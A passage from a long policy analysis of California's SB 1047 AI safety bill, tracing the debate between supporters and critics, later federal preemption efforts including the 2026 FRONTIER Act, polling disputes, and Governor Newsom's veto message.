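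The remaining concern was that the Attorney General, an elected politician, could misuse the clause on other grave harms. One critic imagined Newsom seeing a fake image online, declaring it a threat to democracy and telling the Attorney General to shut down the model that produced it. To win in court, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge that the harm was comparable to mass deaths or $500 million of damage. The critic also made a more plausible argument, that the state might issue non-binding guidance about misinformation and nervous companies might follow it anyway.

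Technology companies would have lobbied in the other direction. When a reader pointed out that California's technology companies have money and influence of their own, Ball agreed that they might capture the division, especially because developers' fees would pay its staff. He considered that an equally serious danger. But industry capture would have made the division less likely to attack AI on behalf of teachers. Legislators eventually removed the division from the bill.

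Ball therefore made a good argument against the bill as it stood when he wrote, but it was a rather poor argument against the version that reached Newsom. The August text was close to what he had said he would prefer, with enforcement by the Attorney General and no dedicated staff. A later legislature might still have brought the division back, but it could have done that whether or not SB 1047 passed.

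### How one state's law binds companies elsewhere

A state's laws affect other states mainly by regulating what is sold within its borders. In 2018 California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork in the state if the mother pig was kept in a very small pen. California raises few pigs, so the rule almost entirely affected farmers elsewhere, and their trade associations sued under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine judges inferred from Congress's power over trade between the states. It bars states from favouring their own businesses, and sometimes from burdening interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify.

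The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the farmers in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). All the justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost always invalid just because it changes how people do business in other states. But a majority accepted that courts can still weigh a law's burdens against its benefits, and Andreessen Horowitz based its case on that point. In a letter to Wiener, the firm called SB 1047's burdens on interstate commerce "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil". The benefits are nil only if the bill would not have prevented any catastrophes, which was in dispute. Rozenshtein, a law professor who wanted Congress to block bills like SB 1047, conceded in the podcast debate with Ball that a violation would be hard to show under current precedent.

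Andreessen Horowitz also argued that a state can legislate only for its own territory. It reasoned that because the bill did not mention any link between a developer and California, it could not bind developers in other states, and companies could avoid it by moving. This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim about interstate commerce. If a developer could escape the law simply by opening an office in another state, the law would place little burden on the other 49 states.

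The pork ruling suggests that moving out of California would not have helped developers much. A farmer in Iowa has to follow Proposition 12 to sell pork to Californians, and a developer that moved to Austin would probably have been in the same position. Ball, who had been unsure in February, had concluded by June that developers could not avoid the bill by leaving, because it would apply to anyone who distributed a model in the state. To escape it, a company would have had to refuse Californian customers, who include much of the technology industry.

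Andreessen Horowitz cited Apple, HP and Tesla, which had moved their headquarters or built large sites outside California, but all three kept selling to Californians, so they are not examples of companies leaving the California market. Its better evidence came from Europe, where Apple and Meta had recently announced that they would hold back some AI models because of regulation. This shows that large companies sometimes keep products out of a rich market, but Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones the following spring, so the episode looks more like a delay than a withdrawal.

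### Should Congress have decided instead?

The more serious objection was that California *could* set rules for the rest of the country. In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (17 June 2024), Ball and Rozenshtein pointed out that most Americans have no vote in California. How much risk to accept for faster progress is a question of values, and they thought the whole country should answer it. They also doubted that a state with a $60 billion budget deficit could hire the experts it needed, or weigh national security without access to classified intelligence.

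They did not want to silence the states altogether. They distinguished rules about models from rules about particular uses, such as AI in hiring, and from general laws about conduct, such as those against fraud. States could keep most of their power over uses and conduct. Congress would take over rules about models, and Ball and Rozenshtein suggested three ways to do it:

- It could bar state laws that hinder the distribution of open-weight models.
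- It could reserve technical standards to federal agencies, while letting each state choose standards for the AI it buys.
- It could limit state liability laws to a presumption that the user is responsible for misuse, which a court could set aside on the evidence.

They admitted that the lines between models, uses and conduct are blurred, and that any such law would affect some rules it was not meant to cover.

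*David Rubenstein, Dean Ball, and Alan Rozenshtein on AI Federalism* (Ball, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), a July episode of Lawfare's podcast, was a debate on this question. Rozenshtein accepted that California sets its own limits on car exhaust, because Los Angeles has a smog problem, but he saw nothing specific to California about the danger of a bioweapon. Rubenstein, also a law professor, answered that $500 million of damage inside California was reason enough for the state to care. He added that a single national rule might satisfy only half the country, whereas 50 states can suit more people by making different choices. That argument holds for rules about hiring software but does not apply well to a frontier model, which a company trains once for users in every state.

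Ball and Rozenshtein made the stronger argument about who should decide, but their proposal required Congress only to stop the states from regulating. Rozenshtein openly accepted that Congress might do nothing more. If national debate produced no safety law, he said, that was the national consensus. Rubenstein expected members of Congress, who answer to voters in their states, to reject a law that blocked state rules without replacing them. He also had a precedent in privacy law. Industry had fought a federal privacy law for years, so states passed their own laws and then would not let Congress replace them with weaker ones.

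An Institute for Law & AI commentary later described the article as a call to preempt all state AI regulation. The article was narrower than that, but the proposals that reached Congress in 2025 were as broad as the commentary's description.

### The moratorium of 2025

Ball had already drafted a narrower federal bill with Van Lindberg and Brian Chau of the Alliance for the Future. Chau's post *Making SB 1047 Illegal* announced the proposal, which would have stopped states from passing what the three considered de facto bans on open research and publishing.

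On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for H.R. 1, a tax and spending bill. One provision would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. The Senate changed this to a "temporary pause" tied to new federal money for broadband. On 1 July it voted 99 to 1 to strike out the provision, section 43201(c), according to *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026).

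Rubenstein's prediction proved accurate. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the moratorium would have removed almost all targeted state regulation and replaced it with nothing. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had examined existing laws on subjects from children's online safety to government use of AI and warned that the moratorium's broad wording might void many of them. The threat to those laws gave people with no interest in catastrophic risk a reason to object, and AI safety groups could not have produced 99 votes by themselves.

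Several of SB 1047's opponents regretted the moratorium's removal. Alliance for the Future's *After Reconciliation* called it "a serious loss for American innovation", and ITIF later described it as a mistake. Adam Thierer made the case for a moratorium again at a congressional hearing that September, noting that Congress had overridden state rules in aviation, railways, and food and drug safety. All three have powerful federal regulators, so they are odd precedents for a moratorium that would have created none. His other example, the light federal policy towards the internet in the late 1990s, was closer to what he wanted.

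Ball, who spent part of 2025 in government and then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, drew a different lesson. In the foundation's *Be It Enacted*, he wrote that his doubts about the political prospects of preemption had grown. His draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would have required frontier developers to meet federal transparency rules in exchange for a three-year "learning period" without a patchwork of precautionary state laws.

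Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws, offering little in return. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported on 19 November that they were circulating new language, this time for the annual defence bill. President Trump had called for a single federal standard. By 4 December passage looked increasingly unlikely, according to Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025). Later that month Trump issued an executive order in favour of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Congress passed the defence bill without any preemption.

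A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the fight over preemption went back to Congress and, in part, to federal agencies. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) concluded in June that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move since the order and was still doing so on 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

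### The bargain of 2026

On 28 January 2026, a coalition asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily while lawmakers worked out a lasting national framework. The signatories of Americans for Prosperity's *Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) included Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and a fellow of the Alliance for the Future, two organizations that had opposed SB 1047.

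In June two House members produced a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had favoured more oversight of AI and was alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Their draft would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits. In exchange, it would have overridden for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

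Bullock, who works on AI safety at the Institute for Law & AI, called this the best federal framework for frontier AI yet introduced, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He worried about how courts would read "specifically regulating", a phrase that no existing preemption law contains. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that slaughterhouses had treated inhumanely. Congress had reserved the regulation of slaughterhouses to the federal government, and the Court held that the sales ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. California's Proposition 12 survived because it conflicted with no federal law of that kind. By the same reasoning as in *Harris*, a state law about chatbots and children might be preempted if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models.

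Yet Bullock accepted much of what Ball and Rozenshtein had said in 2024. He wrote that the federal government has far more capacity to regulate than any state, and that serious work on national security will have to happen there. He also argued that state transparency laws can be easy to satisfy, citing xAI, which complied with California's current law by publishing a bare-bones safety framework. He would have traded the state laws on catastrophic risk for federal ones on the same subject, and he expected an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community to support that trade or at least not oppose it.

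On 16 June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove preemption from the federal AI regulation plan, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan rewrote the part on frontier models and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, promised a uniform national standard for transparency, audits and reports on catastrophic risk. The new text would override state laws only on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules covered. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchasing, according to Trahan's office. That change won over Public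 Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft.

As of early December 2026, no federal law overrides state AI safety laws. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Axios predicted in June that if Democrats retook the House in November, their own framework would probably replace Trahan's deal with Obernolte.

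### Did preemption divide the camps as SB 1047 had?

In 2025 the split over SB 1047 largely carried over to the question of whether federal law should override state AI laws. The Alliance for the Future, ITIF and Thierer, who had all opposed SB 1047, favoured overriding the states, while people who worked on AI safety opposed a moratorium on state laws that offered no federal rules. The Abundance Institute took the same side in January 2026 as in June 2024. The Institute for Progress's position is not established.

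The division weakened once a federal bill contained real safety duties. In *What They're Saying*, Lori Trahan's office collected reactions to the FRONTIER Act from people who had disagreed two years earlier. Nathan Calvin, who had defended SB 1047 against Ball on behalf of the Center for AI Safety, was now general counsel of Encode AI and called the revised bill "very much a step in the right direction". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which had criticised an early version of SB 1047, said it "gets the AI regulatory balance right". A congresswoman's press release naturally leaves out hostile reactions, but Hammond was praising a bill that would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whose staff would presumably work full-time on regulating advanced AI.

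Ball's draft had moved in the same direction in 2025, although his view of the FRONTIER Act is not established. He and Bullock both came to favour trading state rules for federal ones, but their proposals differed in how much each side would have to give up. Ball's three-year pause would have covered precautionary state laws in general. Bullock would have given up only the laws that federal rules replaced, because he expected states to pass stronger ones as AI became more dangerous. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports outside audits of AI companies, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready.

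## Did the camps split over the bill's text, over AI risk, or over interests and trust?

People from both camps welcomed the FRONTIER Act in 2026, so they could evidently agree on a law about catastrophic risk. Why had they fought so hard over SB 1047?

If the camps split over the bill's drafting, the amendments of August 2024 should have won critics over. If they split over AI risk, people who expected dangerous models within a few years should have wanted a law, and the rest should have seen no need for one, whatever the latest text required. If they split over money and mistrust, people should have sided with their funders and friends, and disbelieved the other side even when it was right.

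### Who moved in August

In its July letter, Anthropic attributed most of the opposition to the bill's text, specifically to provisions outside what it called the "safety core". By this it meant that a frontier company should have a safety plan, be honest about it and have a reason to make it work. Anthropic argued that more people would support the bill if legislators removed the rest. It hoped to attract even "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk", since a developer that did not believe in a danger could decline to guard against it and would pay only if proved wrong.

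Legislators then made roughly half of the changes, but Anthropic had promised its support only in return for all of them. In its August letter to Newsom, Anthropic said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but that it was "not certain" of this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. Scott Alexander's later statement in Astral Codex Ten that the company "ultimately came out in support" slightly overstates its position.

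Anthropic gave the bill's text qualified approval, but some of its remaining worries were as much about the officials who would apply it as about the wording. The state could write binding rules for auditors, and the Attorney General could go to court before any harm had happened. Anthropic thought the burdens would probably be manageable if officials showed good judgement, and it urged them not to use the law for unrelated goals.

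Samuel Hammond and Vitalik Buterin also warmed to the bill in August, but most prominent opponents did not. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged on 19 August that the new text was clearer and more flexible, yet still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, objected in a statement quoted by From the New World that there was little evidence California needed the bill, that it made developers liable for other people's uses, that its thresholds had no basis in science, and that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks. Redrafting could have fixed the thresholds, but hardly the other three problems.

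Brian Chau, who writes From the New World, said the bill had gone from nuking Silicon Valley three times to nuking it twice. He conceded that nobody would go to jail now, but said the fines could still bankrupt any individual or small company. His claim about the fines does not fairly describe the August text, whose safety duties did not apply to developers with small budgets.

Chau also accused the Center for AI Safety of misleading people when it advertised the "elimination" of the Frontier Model Division. He said legislators had only renamed it the Board of Frontier Models. But the board had been in the bill alongside the division since June, and Anthropic, which had no reason to make the bill look better, also described the division as eliminated. Chau's criticism still had some merit, because the bill gave some of the division's work to other officials.

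He suspected Wiener of holding back basic changes until August to control public perception of the bill. Others complained about the timing but did not accuse Wiener of using it as a tactic. Anthropic told Newsom that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its proponents had underestimated the cost of unnecessary rules "until very late in the process". After the veto, Dean Ball said in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) that critics had felt they were repeating themselves all summer while the core provisions remained unchanged.

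Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety spoke more warmly of the process in a late August debate on The Cognitive Revolution. He said that strangers on Twitter had found problems the drafters had missed and had helped narrow the definition of a covered model.

### Ball and the compromise he had wanted

Ball had thought Anthropic's July letter sensible and was glad that Wiener took it seriously. Then he read the result. In Hyperdimensional he listed what was still wrong with it, including these points:

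- Anthropic, as he read its letter, had wanted a company's safety plan to largely decide whether the company was liable. The amended bill made the plan one factor among several, and Ball feared that courts would end up holding developers liable whether or not they were at fault.
- Critical harms included cyberattacks for which a model had given "precise instructions", and he said that people could trick nearly any model into giving them. (He left out that the attack also had to cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage.)
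- Developers would have to tell the Attorney General every year how their plans might fall short. A company that published its weights would in effect have to confess that its model was less secure than a closed one, and Ball expected somebody to use the confession against it.
- The Attorney General would receive unredacted plans, which might contain classified information about weapons.

More drafting could have resolved most of these objections. But Ball wondered at the end of the essay whether part of his reaction came from "coming face-to-face with any compromise" on a bill he had always thought fundamentally flawed.

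He was milder in the debate with Calvin. He called the bill "very much improved" and said he was significantly less afraid of what the state agency would do. He thought some other Californian AI bills were worse, including one that, as he described it, would have made an electrician write an impact study before using AI to draft bids for customers. He still opposed SB 1047 because he thought making model developers liable, even slightly, was a radical step.

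The amendments therefore changed Ball's assessment of the bill considerably but did not change his position, which counts against the view that the drafting was the main problem.

### What people expected from AI

Ball usually attributed the split to beliefs about risk. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill* (2024), he wrote that SB 1047 existed to satisfy a small group of people who think the spread of AI endangers humanity. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that he and Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed profoundly about existential risk, and probably also about the nature and limits of intelligence. He doubted that either could persuade the other about that, and returned to debating the bill's provisions.

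The best evidence for his diagnosis is that he, the bill's leading critic, accepted roughly this text under different facts. He wrote in his August essay that if AI became so dangerous that releasing it without extensive testing was wildly irresponsible, and a big company was prepared to publish the weights anyway, something like SB 1047, particularly as amended, would be among the lightest ways to prevent foreseeable harm. But he did not believe he lived in that world, and he thought policy should respond to known facts.

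Anthropic and Ball used nearly the same analogy and drew opposite lessons from it. Ball asked readers to imagine a law from 1984, the year of the first Macintosh, that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm done with their machines. Anthropic agreed that a court should not blame a laptop's maker if a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the maker has no realistic way to stop him. But it argued that a developer can in principle train an AI system to refuse, and so has a duty to try. Such training works well for a model on the developer's own servers but less well for open weights, where users can remove the refusals.

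In the August debate the host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether the dispute was really about how powerful AI would become and how soon. Ball said that for him this was "the fundamental question". He had not decided whether capabilities would make huge leaps every 18 to 24 months for at least the next six years. He saw some merit in the argument by Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, that models only fit curves to data and that their progress would level off, much as self-driving cars had struggled with rare events.

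Calvin was uncertain too, but he saw that as a reason to support the bill. He compared AI to a new virus that might fizzle out or might become a pandemic. Shutting down society at that stage would be too drastic, but starting work on a vaccine would be sensible. He said that only a confident forecast could justify a pause in AI development, but that published safety plans and whistleblower protections would be worth having under almost any forecast. Developers would face no liability for disasters that never happened.

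Ball answered that liability could be expensive even if AI fizzled out. He imagined an ambitious prosecutor suing a developer whose model had played some unclear part in a cyberattack. Investigators seldom know exactly what tools an attacker used or how. A single judge would have to decide what it means for a model to have "materially enabled" the attack, and a foolish ruling could set the standard for the whole country. He and Calvin had fairly similar doubts about the future of AI, but they differed over who had to prove their case before the state acted.

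Outside this small group of writers, people's forecasts about AI are a poor guide to their positions on the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic both seemed to expect very powerful AI soon, as Labenz pointed out, yet OpenAI opposed the bill. Ball attributed this mostly to OpenAI's belief that Congress should decide, and declined to take the more cynical view. Alan Rozenshtein, Ball's ally on preemption, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at perhaps 5 percent and said this was "still a big problem". Calvin mentioned Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who took the risk seriously but thought open source was the best defence against it.

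Some supporters' views on AI risk also didn't match their position on the bill. Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support it. According to Ball in Hyperdimensional, some of them dismissed the possibility of catastrophe but backed the bill anyway, and he thought they just disliked AI.

Alexander attended the progress movement's Berkeley conference in October 2024 and wrote about it in Astral Codex Ten's *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference*. Most of the people he talked to were worried about safety, though he had half expected a crowd of accelerationists. They understood the idea of an intelligence explosion (AI that improves itself faster and faster) and did not know where it would lead. Most of them "continued to awkwardly support AI anyway", out of what he called a generic loyalty to progress. He parodied their position as saying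 that AI might threaten the human race within ten years, and that with a real effort we could shorten that to five. He admitted to some of the same impulse.

If Alexander's impression was right, many progress advocates shared the safety groups' fears, and the camps did not split mainly over whether AI is dangerous. But he warned that he might have drifted towards the worried people without meaning to. He also did not record how many of them had opposed SB 1047, and a person can support AI and still want a law about it.

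### Money and motives

Ball was much harsher about the bill's backers in Pirate Wires than in his debate with Calvin. He argued that Wiener favoured the bill because effective altruists had cultivated him for years. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had given California YIMBY half a million dollars by the time the group sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills, which became law in 2021. Ball described the safety groups as an echo chamber whose advice amounted to putting themselves and their friends in charge. He borrowed the phrase "structurally power-seeking" from an OpenAI employee's post on the forum LessWrong.

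Open Philanthropy did make the grants, but they do not explain much, because its money also reached the progress movement. Wiener had his own reasons to want more housing in San Francisco, and a grant to a housing group is weak evidence about why he took up AI.

Ball made a more specific charge against Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. While working on the bill, Hendrycks had co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services if it passed. Ball also reported that after Pirate Wires covered the matter, Hendrycks announced he would divest. Alexander, whose account relied largely on anonymous supporters of the bill, called Hendrycks incorruptible and said he had given away about $20 million in shares. A footnote corrects this. Hendrycks's stake in the startup, Gray Swan, was worth far less, and the $20 million was equity in Musk's company xAI that Hendrycks says he turned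 down.

Chau's version was cruder. He wrote that "Doomer billionaires" were paying the salaries of the bill's co-sponsor.

Supporters also made accusations about money. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, accused a handful of wealthy technology companies of a "multi-million dollar campaign to spread fear and false information". Wiener told Fortune (2024) that the fight was like the one between the rival gangs in West Side Story, and that he hadn't appreciated "how toxic the division is". He had just published a letter objecting to "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" by Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz.

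Investors with stakes in AI startups had an obvious interest in the outcome, but interests do not predict positions very well either. Critics had said for months that the bill was a plot by big AI companies, above all OpenAI, to shut out smaller rivals, but OpenAI, Google and Meta then opposed it. Calvin said he had not seen any of those critics admit a mistake. People could always find a selfish motive after the fact, for Anthropic as much as for OpenAI, so finding one is weak evidence that interests determined a company's position. Ball and Mowshowitz, who did more than almost anyone to set out the arguments, have no established financial stake comparable to the investors'.

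Alexander found one sign that public investors expected almost no damage from the bill. After the veto, the shares of Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about half a percent on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law the day before, so the veto should have lifted these shares more than the index, by about a third of whatever damage investors expected. The test is weak evidence about small private startups, though Alexander replied that Nvidia sells chips to them.

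### Jail terms and kill switches

The nastiest arguments were about honesty. A Brookings essay accused the bill's opponents of spreading false claims, including claims about how confident developers had to be about safety, what perjury means, how far the "kill switch" duty reached, and whom the bill covered. The essay also acknowledged that there had been real problems. Under the 16 May text, for example, one developer could alter another's model indefinitely without taking over the liability.

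The claim about jail grew out of the perjury clause in early versions of the bill. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) said that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the new regulator could put a developer in jail, which is fair if the misrepresentation is deliberate. But dozens of startup founders signed a letter, organised by Y Combinator, claiming that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Garrison Lovely quotes the letter in *Lies and deception* and rightly calls that claim flatly untrue. By August, Chau was writing that the earlier text would have meant "arresting researchers for publishing open source models".

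Alexander and Lovely both thought that Andreessen Horowitz had run a dishonest campaign. In a reply to Wiener on 2 August, the firm had already called his aim of protecting Californians laudable, rejected the charge of fearmongering, and stood by its reading of the criminal penalties and the shutdown requirement (a16z, 2024). It could point out that Anthropic had also asked legislators to remove the references to perjury and criminal penalties, though only because Anthropic thought the bill did not need them.

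Some false statements about the bill were honest mistakes. In October, after the veto, Rozenshtein asked on his podcast whether the kill switch requirement wouldn't have effectively banned advanced open-source models. He had written about the bill and debated it, but he was still working from the original version. Ball, who had opposed the bill, corrected him, explaining that the drafters had removed the requirement for open-source models. Kevin Frazier, the other guest, added that a company that spent over $10 million on fine-tuning would have to be able to shut down its own model. If Rozenshtein and his colleagues needed to sort this out among themselves, a startup founder could easily have got it wrong in good faith.

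Ball thought supporters had distorted the truth too. In the August debate, he complained that Wiener had described the bill's liability as "profoundly" narrower than existing law. Ball said nobody knew that, because courts had rarely held software developers liable for negligence and many software licences waive liability. Calvin agreed that such lawsuits had seldom succeeded but said critics overrated the waivers, because a licence is a contract between a developer and a user, and a bank hacked by someone using the model would never have signed it. He expected courts to find somebody responsible after a catastrophe, as they had with the drug maker Purdue Pharma over opioids.

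### Whom to trust with a vague standard

Some of the mistrust was sincere. Steve Newman, who was starting a project to make arguments about AI more constructive, took part in the August debate and noticed that people expected the same text to have different effects. Some thought officials in Sacramento would apply the bill with restraint, while others thought each rule would lead to a stricter one. People also disagreed about whether AI companies would keep their voluntary promises as competition increased. According to the Carnegie Endowment, supporters said that the bill merely formalised commitments most developers had already made. That reassures people who fear new burdens, but it doesn't persuade people who think the companies would have kept their promises anyway.

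Ball distrusted Sacramento but trusted Congress to act if models became frightening. Newman had lost that faith after Covid, when the government failed to fund nasal vaccines and better monitoring for the next outbreak, although both would have cost far less than another pandemic. Ball remembered that the government had moved fast during the same period. Calvin thought it would certainly act in a crisis, but in a panic and behind closed doors. The result, he thought, might look like the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after the September 11 attacks, so people who loved open innovation should prefer a bill they could argue about on Twitter. Ball agreed that such a panicked response was the main risk of waiting.

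### Two polls

Both sides said that the public agreed with them. The *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, found in July that 59 percent of Californians favoured the bill and 20 percent opposed it. Interviewers mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as the worry that such laws hit small and open-source developers hardest. Another AIPI survey found 65 percent support for the bill as written. The release for that survey, AIPI's *Poll*, described Anthropic as lobbying against the bill's passage, although the company had offered to support the bill if it was changed.

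In August the polling firm Bold Decision got the opposite result, 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt 2024), the memo on the poll, includes the questions. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. The question included no reason to support the bill and no description of what it was meant to prevent. Alexander called the poll biased, which seems right.

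Ball and AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, then jointly wrote poll questions that mentioned the safety protocols, the audits, the new state board and the Attorney General's power to sue, and gave each side's main argument. In mid-September, 62 percent of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it, according to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. A majority of Republicans supported it.

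The margin was close to the one AIPI had found in July, so AIPI's own wording had probably not distorted the July result much. But support looked softer in the follow-up questions. When respondents read longer arguments from both sides, 54 percent agreed more with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. When they read lists of well-known people and groups on each side, the figures were 48 and 33 percent.

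The balance of opinion differed by 55 points between Bold Decision's survey and the joint one, which were about a month apart. Most voters probably had no settled view of SB 1047 and reacted to whatever the pollster had just told them. Still, the bill's best-known critic agreed on a fair question with a group that wanted it passed, and put his name to an answer he cannot have liked, which suggests some trust between the two sides.

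### The litmus test

Frazier, who had called the bill a "litmus test", added that people who didn't support it could not expect much of a welcome in the AI safety community. People on social media accused opponents of wanting the end of the world and supporters of hating innovation. This suggests another reason why so few critics changed position in August, since a better draft does not make switching any easier once a position shows which group somebody belongs to.

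Alexander thought it was good that both sides had stated their beliefs loudly, because in a few years "nobody will be able to lie about which side" they had been on. Ball ended the August debate with an argument that he called vibes-based and admitted was not substantive. He said that the industry disliked the bill, that researchers were not wild about it, and that the American technology sector might start feeling sorry for itself if it passed.

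But people did not always judge their opponents by camp. Ball said he had made friends through the fight and that many people on both sides had argued in good faith. After the veto he called some of the criticism of Wiener unfair, although he had contributed a good deal of it himself. At the Berkeley conference, Alexander went to a session on SB 1047 where lobbyists and California experts quarrelled about whether the legislature ever turns a bill down. They agreed only on their respect for Wiener, which was shared even by those "whose careers centered around thwarting him".

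### What the evidence cannot separate

Among writers who explained their positions at length, different beliefs about how soon AI would become dangerous were probably the biggest cause of the split. Ball said after the veto that these beliefs accounted for a substantial part of it, but not all. The bill's text mattered most to Anthropic and to people in the middle, such as Hammond and Buterin. Interests explain the volume of the investors' campaign better than they explain the views of the progress movement's writers.

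No one can know how Ball would have reacted if Wiener had introduced the August text in February. By the time he read it, he had spent six months arguing against earlier versions, and he suspected that he was resisting any compromise. People's beliefs about AI also depended on whom they listened to. Ball took his doubts about AI progress partly from an investor who was fighting the bill, while Calvin relied on Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who supported it. People may have chosen a camp because of their forecasts, but they may also have adopted the forecasts of a camp they had already joined.

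A cleaner test would be to ask the same people about the same text after the evidence about AI had changed. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, but its text was different, and it would have put the federal government in charge instead of California.

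## Why did Governor Newsom veto the bill, and whose arguments did he use?

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 singled out AI models by their size and cost rather than by the risks they pose in use. Some of the bill's critics had made similar objections, but he left out the arguments they cared about most, which concerned open-weight models, liability and the tendency of regulators to grow. He also endorsed two things many of them disliked: rules for particular uses of AI and a separate California policy. Even people who welcomed the veto found the message hard to follow.

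### Before the decision

On 17 September 2024, eight days after the bill reached him, Newsom discussed it on stage at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference. He worried about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024). He said he had to consider demonstrable risks versus hypothetical ones, and added, "I can't solve for everything." Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) quotes him on California's lead in AI: "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that."

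Any of the bill's critics could have said this. But Newsom also spoke of a responsibility to address the "more extreme concerns" about AI, which he said many people shared, including the technology's biggest promoters. He had listened to two leaders in the field argue backstage at an AI conference over whether he should sign. He told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill like this, "it depends on who the last person on the call was" (*Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, 2024).

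### The veto message, point by point

In the best-known passage of his veto message, Newsom wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

Newsom complained that the bill missed small models, whereas most critics had feared that it would cover them. Ball had warned in February that the equal-capability clause would cover startups, and AEI published a commentary predicting that it would catch the small language models Microsoft was developing. Legislators removed the clause before Newsom made his complaint. The coalition had come closer to his view in its June letter, when it complained that later models could escape the law even if they were equally capable. So had two House Democrats, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, in an August letter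 published by House Science Committee Democrats. They wanted legislators to find ways for small firms to comply safely with "the same requirements as large firms". But all of these critics argued against the bill, and none asked for a version that covered more companies.

Newsom was partly right about the facts. While the bill was on his desk, OpenAI released its o1 models, which write out thousands of words of hidden reasoning before they answer. This moves much of the computing from training to use. Ball said on the podcast with Rozenshtein and colleagues that the o1 models did not appear to be large enough for SB 1047 to cover, although they had the best benchmark scores on the market. He gave Newsom credit for seeing how hard it is to choose a threshold, and Anthropic's training figures for 2026 have since strengthened the point. But the o1 models were general-purpose, and Newsom gave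 no example of a small *specialised* model that might be dangerous, such as one trained on the genetic sequences of viruses.

He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it instead applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. For example, if a hospital used a small model to set drug doses and a shop used a very large one to answer questions about its opening hours, SB 1047 would have covered only the shop's model. However, Newsom's description of the bill as a set of standards for functions was misleading, because the duties would have fallen on the company that developed the model, mostly before release, and not on the shop.

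This objection resembles one in a veto request that eight organisations signed in August and NetChoice (2024) published. They wrote that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". But they wanted the law to punish people who misuse AI, normally after the misuse has happened. Newsom was talking about risky settings, where rules would bind the hospital before anything had gone wrong.

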